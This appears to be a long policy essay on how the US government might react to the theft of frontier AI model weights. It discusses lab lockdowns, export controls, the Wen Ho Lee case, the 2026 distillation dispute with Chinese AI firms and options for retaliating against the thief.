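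The American government was slow to decide because so many officials and scientists had a say. Truman's first order on the hydrogen bomb came four months after the announcement of the Soviet test. In that time his advisers wrote papers against the bomb and the Joint Chiefs resisted a crash programme. An AI company could decide in an afternoon to shorten the testing of its next model.

Even with four months, the government left some technical checks undone. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that scientists could have done the calculations that ruled out the 1946 design before Truman made his decision, because the data already existed. The physicist Richard Garwin said they could also have made the measurements by then. Truman committed the country to a weapon whose basic design was wrong. The mistake wasted some effort, but nobody could have built the faulty bomb by accident. An AI developer that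 skipped its checks in a hurry, by contrast, could well finish the model and release it.

The government also had unusual power over the programme, because the Commission controlled the country's only nuclear weapons laboratory, the plants and the nuclear material. Los Alamos had no American competitor that could gain ground while it reorganised, and no shareholders who could object. Truman could raise the programme's priority by approving a report. A president would need some control over OpenAI or Anthropic before doing the same there.

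## Would the government take over or lock down the laboratories?

Unlike Los Alamos, OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, and their models run on their own computers or those of other private companies. After a theft, many officials would want more control over the companies and the computers. The theft might persuade Congress to grant it, since American lawmakers have often created new powers only after a disaster. Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon.

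### From help to ownership

The government has several options short of owning a laboratory, listed here roughly from least to most control.

| Step | What the government does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | Tells developers who is attacking them and how | Nothing, but the developer can ignore the advice |
| Security staff on site | Sends specialists to test and guard the network | The developer's consent |
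| Clearances and closed networks | Vets employees and moves the work to computers cut off from the internet | Consent, or a law that requires it |
| Contract conditions | Buys only from developers that meet a security standard | A developer that wants the contract |
| Orders under existing law | Requires licences for exports, or priority for government orders | A statute that covers the case |
| State project | Owns the laboratory or directs its work | Consent, or a new law |

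The Cipher Brief's article proposes the mildest steps, including classified briefings like those that operators of critical infrastructure already get, and voluntary guidelines from CISA, the NSA and the FBI. It also recommends that the president declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, which would give developers one agency responsible for helping them, as electricity companies have in the Department of Energy. The government could start the briefings within days of a theft, but a developer with an intruder in its network would also need people to do the repairs.

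According to Mehta, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that stronger protection would require developers to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

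Buying a stake in a laboratory wouldn't necessarily give the government control of it. Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps* (2026) reports that federal departments have committed $30.8 billion to 49 equity and similar deals since January 2025. The government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without a board seat or any right to information, and agreed to vote with the board. On the same terms, it could buy a tenth of OpenAI and have no say in who can open the weight files.

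### What a president could order without Congress

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before others, and lets him direct scarce goods to national defence. After a theft, he could use it to get a developer secure hardware ahead of other customers. It is less clear whether he could order a developer to hand over a model or rebuild its network. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't normally supply, and no court has decided how they apply to AI. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models.

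Another part of the act lets officials demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report how they protected their weights, and Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025. A president could restore it after a theft if Congress has kept renewing the act. But he could not use the act to seize a laboratory, because Congress let the act's requisition powers lapse in 1953. Truman seized the steel mills without a statute in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

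Export controls have been the government's fastest tool. The Commerce Department can require a licence for sending technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs licences for certain items. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and followed the discovery that users could bypass their safeguards. Mills says this was the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress says the controls forced both models out of public access. The removal was temporary, and Anthropic released a new version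 of Fable in September.

The department could write such a letter within days of a theft and bar a developer from giving foreign employees access to its weights. It could not use export controls to vet American employees or make the developer disconnect its computers from the internet. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the licence requirement.

The government can also set conditions as a customer. A company that does classified work must get clearances for the staff involved and use approved buildings and networks. These rules cover only the classified work, so a developer could keep a secure copy of its model for the Pentagon and a less secure copy for everyone else, and a thief would take the less secure one. The government can withdraw its business too. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) notes that the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain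 risk early in the year. Losing government business may hurt a company, but it also gives officials less influence over how the company guards its weights.

Secrecy law gives the government limited power over private AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. No such law exists for AI. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it, and they can impose secrecy on a private invention mainly when the inventor applies for a patent. An OpenAI engineer who described a new training method to a friend might break a contract and trade secret law, but would not be revealing a state secret.

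A president could therefore achieve much of a lockdown through voluntary agreements, especially with a company embarrassed by a theft. The president would need an act of Congress to require clearances and closed networks at every frontier laboratory, or to take one over against its owners' wishes.

### The suspected theft of the W-88 design

The closest American precedent for a lockdown after a theft involved laboratories that the government already owned. In 1995 a source approached the CIA with Chinese documents, one of which, dated 1988, contained classified details of the W-88, a compact thermonuclear warhead designed at Los Alamos for submarine-launched missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had been directing the source. Nobody has publicly explained why China would reveal what it knew.

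Investigators at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, assumed the leak came from Los Alamos. They looked for employees who had worked with the information and travelled to China, and settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who wrote software for simulating warheads. The FBI investigated him for about three years and found no evidence that he had given China the design.

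The affair had little effect on the laboratories until it became public. The New York Times reported the suspected theft on 6 March 1999, and Los Alamos fired Lee two days later. On 25 May a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox released the public version of its report. The Cox Report stated that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and that this put China's design knowledge on a par with America's.

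The intelligence agencies had been more cautious in April. They judged that espionage had probably accelerated China's work on future weapons, partly by helping its designers avoid less promising approaches, but found that it had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed force. Congress acted on the more alarming account in the Cox Report, which a group of Stanford scholars later criticised for inflammatory language and weakly supported claims.

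Searches of Lee's computer then showed that he had copied simulation software from the secure network to an open one and then onto portable tapes. In December 1999 a grand jury charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information, none of them for espionage. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. The case collapsed in 2000, after an FBI agent admitted that some of his testimony against Lee had been wrong. Lee pleaded guilty to one count and the prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologised to him and said that the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation".

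A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows found that the Energy Department never had good grounds for tracing the leak to Los Alamos. Hundreds of people at other agencies and contractors had access to similar information. Nobody has ever been charged with the W-88 theft.

An AI developer might make the same mistake. Its weights sit on servers that cloud companies run, and its engineers, contractors and outside testers may have some access. Investigators under political pressure could easily settle on a foreign-born engineer with a careless habit of copying files. In late 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, who allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, cited the case as evidence of how far people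 will go to supplant American leadership, though he did not say a state was involved.

### What the crackdown cost

The government tightened security at the weapons laboratories before anyone had established how the W-88 information leaked. In April 1999 Los Alamos and the two other weapons laboratories halted classified computer work for up to two weeks. That autumn Congress ordered background reviews of visitors from countries on a "sensitive" list, temporarily suspended their visits, and required polygraph tests for people in the most sensitive programmes. It also created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the Energy Department, to run the weapons laboratories.

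The next year, Congress widened the polygraph requirement so that it could have covered more than 20,000 people. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined whether such screening works. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners relaxed the test until it flagged only about 40 people, eight of the spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff, and the department narrowed its programme in 2006.

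Two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, studied Los Alamos in 2000 after two hard drives with classified data disappeared for several weeks. They found a demoralised laboratory, where the handling of Wen Ho Lee's case and the hunt for the drives had left scientists afraid of the consequences of honest mistakes. In 2002 a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that the Energy Department's security rules were damaging its science without providing good security. Asian American academic groups had urged scientists of Asian descent not to apply to the laboratories.

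The most expensive interruption came in 2004, when Los Alamos stopped almost all its work after an inventory showed two classified disks missing. The laboratory resumed work in stages over the following months. Investigators later found that the disks had never existed. The Government Accountability Office reported cost estimates ranging from about $120 million, the laboratory's figure, to about $370 million, the NNSA's.

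The new agency didn't solve the management problem either. In 2014, a congressionally appointed panel concluded that the reform, as carried out, had failed to produce the effective organisation lawmakers wanted.

None of these reviews measured how much the rules slowed research, but they suggest that much of the harm came from suspicion and hasty rules rather than from secrecy, which the laboratories had worked under since 1943. AI developers would have to adjust to all three at once. In 1999 officials could accept slower laboratories because the United States was in no urgent weapons race. It had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and was not building new types of warhead. Officials would find delays harder to accept if a rival were running a stolen copy of the best American model.

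### The case for an early lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government should help secure the laboratories long before a disaster. He proposes measures well beyond what any AI company does. Developers would move their models to data centres with no outside connections, guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling secrets, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA would regularly test security by trying to break in.

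He thinks companies cannot do this alone. They can't threaten employees with prison for leaking, and they lack the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still be able to steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project would bring the probability below 10 per cent.

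Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that security slows research. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown on its own loses ground to its American competitors, so none volunteers. If the government imposes the same slowdown on all of them, none falls behind another, and the country keeps a lead that it would otherwise lose to spies. He adds that a crackdown will come eventually, and that a laboratory that has improved its security step by step will suffer less than one that has to do everything in the middle of a race, partly because some of the work, such as redesigning computing clusters, takes years.

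His comparison sets research at 90 per cent speed against an advantage of zero "with everything instantly stolen", which is the worst case. A fairer test would weigh the months that security costs against the months it is likely to save. Take the developer whose nine-month lead falls to two after a theft. A 10 per cent slowdown costs about 1.2 months a year, so it pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 17 percentage points. A 30 per cent slowdown costs 3.6 months a year and has to cut the chance by more than 51 points. If Aschenbrenner's expert is right, a government project would lower the chance from more than half to less than a tenth, which would justify the smaller slowdown but perhaps not the larger one. (This is only a rough guide. It leaves out, for example, the harm a thief could do with a stolen model.)

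Aschenbrenner's example of successful secrecy comes from 1940, when Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, made the same measurement badly and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. Germany turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and its bomb project failed. Fermi's silence may have mattered less than this account suggests, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result, but the army judged pure graphite too expensive.

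His own list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, which raises doubt about how well the government would guard the laboratories. Fuchs also spied from a laboratory with guards, vetting and censored mail. Government security makes theft much harder, but it hasn't reliably stopped the best spies.

### The case against a state project

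A lockdown would make outside checks on the developers much harder. METR and the British AI Security Institute can currently test American models and publish what they find. If the government classified the models, METR's staff would need clearances, British testers would need an agreement between governments, and officials would decide what either could publish. Researchers who resigned to warn the public about a danger could face prosecution if they revealed classified details.

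If staff needed security clearances, the laboratories would also lose many of their researchers, since American clearances generally go only to citizens. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, slightly more had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a strict citizenship rule would still exclude a large share of the people who build these models and study their safety. Some of those excluded might take their knowledge to a rival country.

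Classification could make safety research worse even if nobody left. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception in one company's model can now publish it, and other companies can check it and use it. In a closed project, people who don't know about the method would keep making mistakes it could prevent. The government could keep the weights secret and still let researchers publish safety work. But work on how models behave often reveals something about how developers trained them, so cautious officials would tend to refuse permission.

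Others worry about who would control the AI that a state project built. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House must approve a model before release, it can extract concessions from the developer and eventually influence what the model is allowed to say. This argument is about approving new products, but it applies more strongly to a state project, in which a few officials would directly control the most capable AI. They could use it for surveillance or against political opponents, and no competing laboratory would have a comparable system. Supporters of a state project can reply that voters choose the president but not the head of an AI company. That reply is persuasive only if Congress and the courts can see what the project is doing.

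Merging the laboratories would have mixed effects on security. One site is easier to defend than five, and the government could put its best people there. But a thief who got in would find every American method and model in the same place.

### Would a lockdown slow the race?

If the government locked down all American developers, the victim of a theft would have less reason to skimp on repairing its network. It could stop work for six weeks without losing six weeks to its American rivals, because they would be making similar repairs.

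A lockdown would slow the victim relative to the thief. If the victim's lead were already down to two months and security slowed its work by 10 per cent, a rival working at the victim's old pace would catch up in 20 months. At 30 per cent, the rival would need less than seven. The lockdown would still make sense if the thief were likely to steal the next model too, but the victim would feel more pressure to make up the lost time elsewhere, most easily by cutting back on testing.

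A state project could ease the race at home, though how much depends on when the government creates it. In the Oxford model, the leader's safety is 0.4 when an American follower is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.25. Suppose the best Chinese laboratory is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.5. If the government merges the American teams, the Chinese laboratory becomes the nearest rival and the leader's safety doubles to 0.8. But if a theft has already brought the Chinese laboratory to within 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 with or without a merger. Pooling the American companies' chips might widen the gap again. If it added 0.2 to the project's capability, safety would rise to 0.6.

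Officials might also fear a Chinese success more than company managers do, which would raise the enmity and reduce the benefit. After Fuchs's exposure, Johnson asked for an all-out hydrogen bomb programme before anyone had shown that the Soviet Union had gained a usable design. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make the other risks easier to manage, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

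Aschenbrenner wants developers to use the protected lead for safety work, and suggests that one could take an extra six months to make a superintelligent system safe. A lockdown alone would not require this. Clearances and closed networks control who can reach a model, but the company or the government would still decide when to build the next one. A law that imposed a lockdown could also require a minimum period of testing, which the government could enforce on every American developer at once. Without such a rule, a lockdown after a theft would probably protect a faster programme.

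### American policy in December 2026

The administration has avoided formal control over the developers but has intervened in particular cases. Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Yet the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic the same month, and OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first limit its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted users. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed under pressure and said such a process should not become the long-term default. RANE also warns that such restrictions could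 slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, does not change these powers. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The published summaries mention no duty to protect weights or report their theft. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a commitment to prevent unintended access to technical systems, which concerns models that break into other people's computers. An auditor could choose to examine weight security as part of a company's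 cyber controls. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, although both companies host other developers' models in their data centres.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, with Clayton in charge. It is a coordinating group of senior officials, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group will review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. It has set up a committee on reporting and response. The report is due after 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The restriction to existing authorities suggests that officials plan to use briefings, contracts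 and export letters, at least for now.

Some people outside the administration want more. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release and generally to follow its recommendations. The reviews would look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, but the bill would not require a lockdown of the laboratories.

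Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats to 173, and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists promised investigations of AI companies and a new cross-party House caucus that plans to assess incidents in which AI systems are compromised. It also describes Trump's response to suspected Chinese espionage at Nvidia that autumn. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it did so 11 days later. The Commerce Department also tightened chip rules that month. The case involved no stolen model, but it suggests that this president might protect a leading company's managers after a security failure and leave them to fix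 it.

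## Would the government retaliate against the thief?

While Trump was helping Jensen Huang back into his job, the Commerce Department punished Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia affair. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the department put it and six related companies on the Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American technology, and officials usually refuse it.

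A government that blamed a foreign state for stealing a model's weights would face pressure to punish those responsible. It would want to limit the thief's use of the copy and discourage another theft, but few penalties do both.

### The options

| Response | What it does to the thief | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Embarrasses it and warns other possible victims | Costs the thief little |
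| Indictment | Exposes individual spies to arrest abroad | They can stay at home |
| Financial sanctions | Freeze assets in the United States and block dollar payments | Do little to an intelligence service |
| Trade blacklist | Cuts a company off from American technology | The company can set up new subsidiaries |
| Chip controls | Reduce the computing power for running and training models | Most are already in force against China |
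| Covert sabotage | Damages the thief's computers or data | Copies of the weights survive |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres | Could start a war |

Indictments of foreign state hackers seldom lead to a trial. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none has appeared in court. Prosecutors did convict Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was arrested in Belgium in 2018 after travelling there to collect secrets from GE Aviation, a jet engine maker. A judge sentenced him to 20 years, and in 2024 the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange. Someone who steals weights over the internet would probably be harder to arrest, because they would not need to leave their own country.

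Chip controls are the strongest penalty short of sabotage because they directly limit the thief's use of the model. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about 1 million of its 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad, so cutting off all of those rentals would reduce its computing power by more than a third. But the United States has already imposed most of its chip controls without waiting for a theft, so it has fewer left to threaten a thief with.

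No treaty forbids spying in peacetime. Countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law and accept that their own spies run the same risk. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although a particular method might be. Copying a file would almost certainly not count as a use of force, which the United Nations Charter forbids. It would be even less likely to count as an armed attack, which would entitle the victim to fight back in self-defence.

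The victim's government could take any unfriendly but lawful step, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips. If the theft broke an international obligation, it could also take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that become lawful if they are proportionate, avoid force and aim to make the other side stop. Sabotage that wrecks equipment would probably count as force. The experts behind the first Tallinn Manual agreed that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force. A missile strike on a data centre would certainly be one. A president might order either, but the government would then have broken the law more seriously than the thief, and allies would find it harder to support.

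### The distillation dispute

The United States has never publicly responded to the theft of a leading model's weights, but in 2026 it had to respond to Chinese companies that were distilling American models. In February OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically, and had disguised the requests by sending them through other companies' services. Anthropic attributed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

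Blocking the copiers' accounts had not stopped them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and replacements that appeared within hours of a ban. It argues that copying will continue as long as it costs the copiers almost nothing. It recommends that the government first add the companies to the Entity List, then limit their access to rented computing power and penalize individual executives, and freeze the companies' assets only if they continue. Each step would come with stated conditions for reversing it.

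On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, signed memorandum NSTM-4. As quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop defences, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but the memorandum imposed no penalty. A day later the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three Chinese companies, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

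The bill would give officials 180 days to identify the copiers and would require a public list of them. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a president can bargain with a penalty only if he is free to withhold it.

The administration was already holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reported in June that a panel of officials had approved DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms for the Entity List, but that the administration had not added them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026), from a state-run Chinese newspaper, dates the panel's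 approval to 2025, before the American companies' February disclosures, and quotes experts who called the delay a positive signal. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused the United States of using the list to suppress Chinese companies.

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model that the British and American institutes tested for hacking. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of building the model by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot has denied that the gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

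American and Chinese officials also discussed the matter privately that month in Chengdu. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. The threats had some effect on Chinese developers, who have since asked their industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

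On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered it. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and linked particular American models to particular Chinese ones, such as Fable 5 to Kimi K3.

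The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Still, a government seeking allies' support for sanctions over a theft would need to make a more careful public case.

The Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington went ahead a few weeks later.

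### What was threatened and what was done

Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. By early December, it still appears not to have listed any company or imposed financial sanctions on any of the six companies over distillation.

| Measure | Who raised it | Position in early December 2026 |
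|---|---|---|
| Naming the companies | The White House, April | Done in September |
| Diplomatic warnings | State Department, April; Commerce Department, July | Delivered; China made no concrete commitment |
| Entity List | The House bill, April; Bessent, July | None over distillation; Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 for helping China's military |
| Financial sanctions | The House bill, April; Bessent, July | None over distillation |
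| Altered answers to suspected copiers | The security agencies, September | Companies have strengthened their defences |
| Ban on Chinese models in government systems | Two House committee chairmen, November | Covers DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies; the wider ban is a proposal |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | The administration, for wider reasons | In force since 19 November |

Congress had not acted either. Hansen (2026) was still urging it to pass the bill in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The proposed ban on Chinese models comes from the joint House report on Chinese AI. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the report's 12 recommendations.

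On 16 November the Commerce Department issued the harshest measure of the year, a rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The department did not present it as a punishment for distillation. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the department said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing controls. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their users. Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips, with exceptions for American firms.

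Domestic politics seem to have decided the timing. The rule came days after Huang's resignation, and after Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting slowly against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release (The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026). Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

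Trump left to meet Xi on the day the department issued the rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. One obvious option was to let China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these metals, and the suspension was due to end later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. China's account of their meeting did not mention chips, and the trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. After the summit, Bessent described the chip limits as proof of a firm line. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he talks about the tighter limits on chips and remote access that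 the government had imposed, but the article does not mention the sanctions he had brought up in July.

The practical measures have hurt Chinese developers more than the accusations. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed the delay on American companies' better defences against distillation. The same person thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

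These accounts are anonymous, and the companies may have reasons to exaggerate or make excuses. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and claims that it performs as well as models three or four times its size. Still, the explanation makes sense technically. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation slows the later stages of training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. Losing rented chips affects pretraining, which needs far more computing power.

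The rule also has a drawback for the United States. Z.AI and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, and losing access to American suppliers gives them more reason to make those systems work. The department can let operators that already serve Chinese companies continue, though some of them must have permission by 17 February 2027. It will review requests case by case, so the rule may be looser in practice.

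### Would a theft of weights bring a harsher response?

Distillation is not illegal in itself, though it usually breaks the American company's terms of use. Just Security considers it unsettled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Breaking into a developer's network to copy its weights is plainly a crime under American law, and few lawyers would doubt that closely guarded weights are a trade secret. A state agency would also probably be responsible for a theft on that scale, whereas the September advisory accused companies.

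Developers can defend against distillation by closing accounts or giving worse answers, and these defences seem to be working. They don't work on a stolen copy, so politicians who had left distillation largely to the companies would have to either punish the thief or visibly do nothing.

The main argument for expecting restraint is that governments treat ordinary spying as fair play. When China stole 22 million security clearance files from the US government, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. American officials do object to stealing secrets to help companies compete, and the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping makes the same distinction. Stealing a frontier model could count as both kinds of spying, because China could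 give the same file to its army and to DeepSeek. American officials would probably emphasise the commercial use, since it gives them a principle to enforce, and China would presumably deny everything.

The response would also depend on who the thief is. In April 2021 the United States responded to SolarWinds, a Russian espionage operation against government agencies and companies, by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. Three months later it blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft's email software around the world. Dozens of allies joined the accusation, but the United States imposed no sanctions. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that, to protect the trade truce with China, the administration had dropped a plan to sanction the ministry over the hacking of American telephone companies. China trades far more than Russia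 does, and it controls minerals that American industry needs.

The government would therefore probably respond to a theft of weights with public accusations, indictments and blacklisting of whichever laboratory received the model, and with tighter chip limits if the timing suited the president. This response would go further than what the six companies have faced over distillation, but it would not get the model back. It would also come late, perhaps months after the thief had used up most of the model's advantage. If the government learned of the theft from a secret source, it might prefer to respond covertly.

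### The Farewell affair

In the early 1980s the United States learned what Soviet spies were trying to steal and arranged for them to steal faulty versions. The information came from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the part of the KGB that collected Western technology. He had offered his services to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him in July 1981.

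Gus Weiss, who worked on technology and trade at the National Security Council, described what followed in a 1996 article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Vetrov had supplied about 4,000 documents, which included the KGB's list of the technology it wanted and identified some 200 officers who collected it abroad. Weiss concluded that American research was supporting the Soviet military.

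In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA director, that the agency itself supply the items on the list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. He thought the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything their spies had stolen, including the genuine goods. Casey liked the idea and Reagan approved it. According to Weiss, American companies helped to prepare the goods. Doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into use on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. In 1984 and 1985 the United States and its allies shut down the KGB's network of technology collectors.

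Vetrov's existence and his documents are well established, as are the expulsions that followed in several countries. The evidence for the effects of the faulty goods is largely Weiss's account. He was a participant who wrote more than ten years later and described the results in only a few sentences, without supporting documents.

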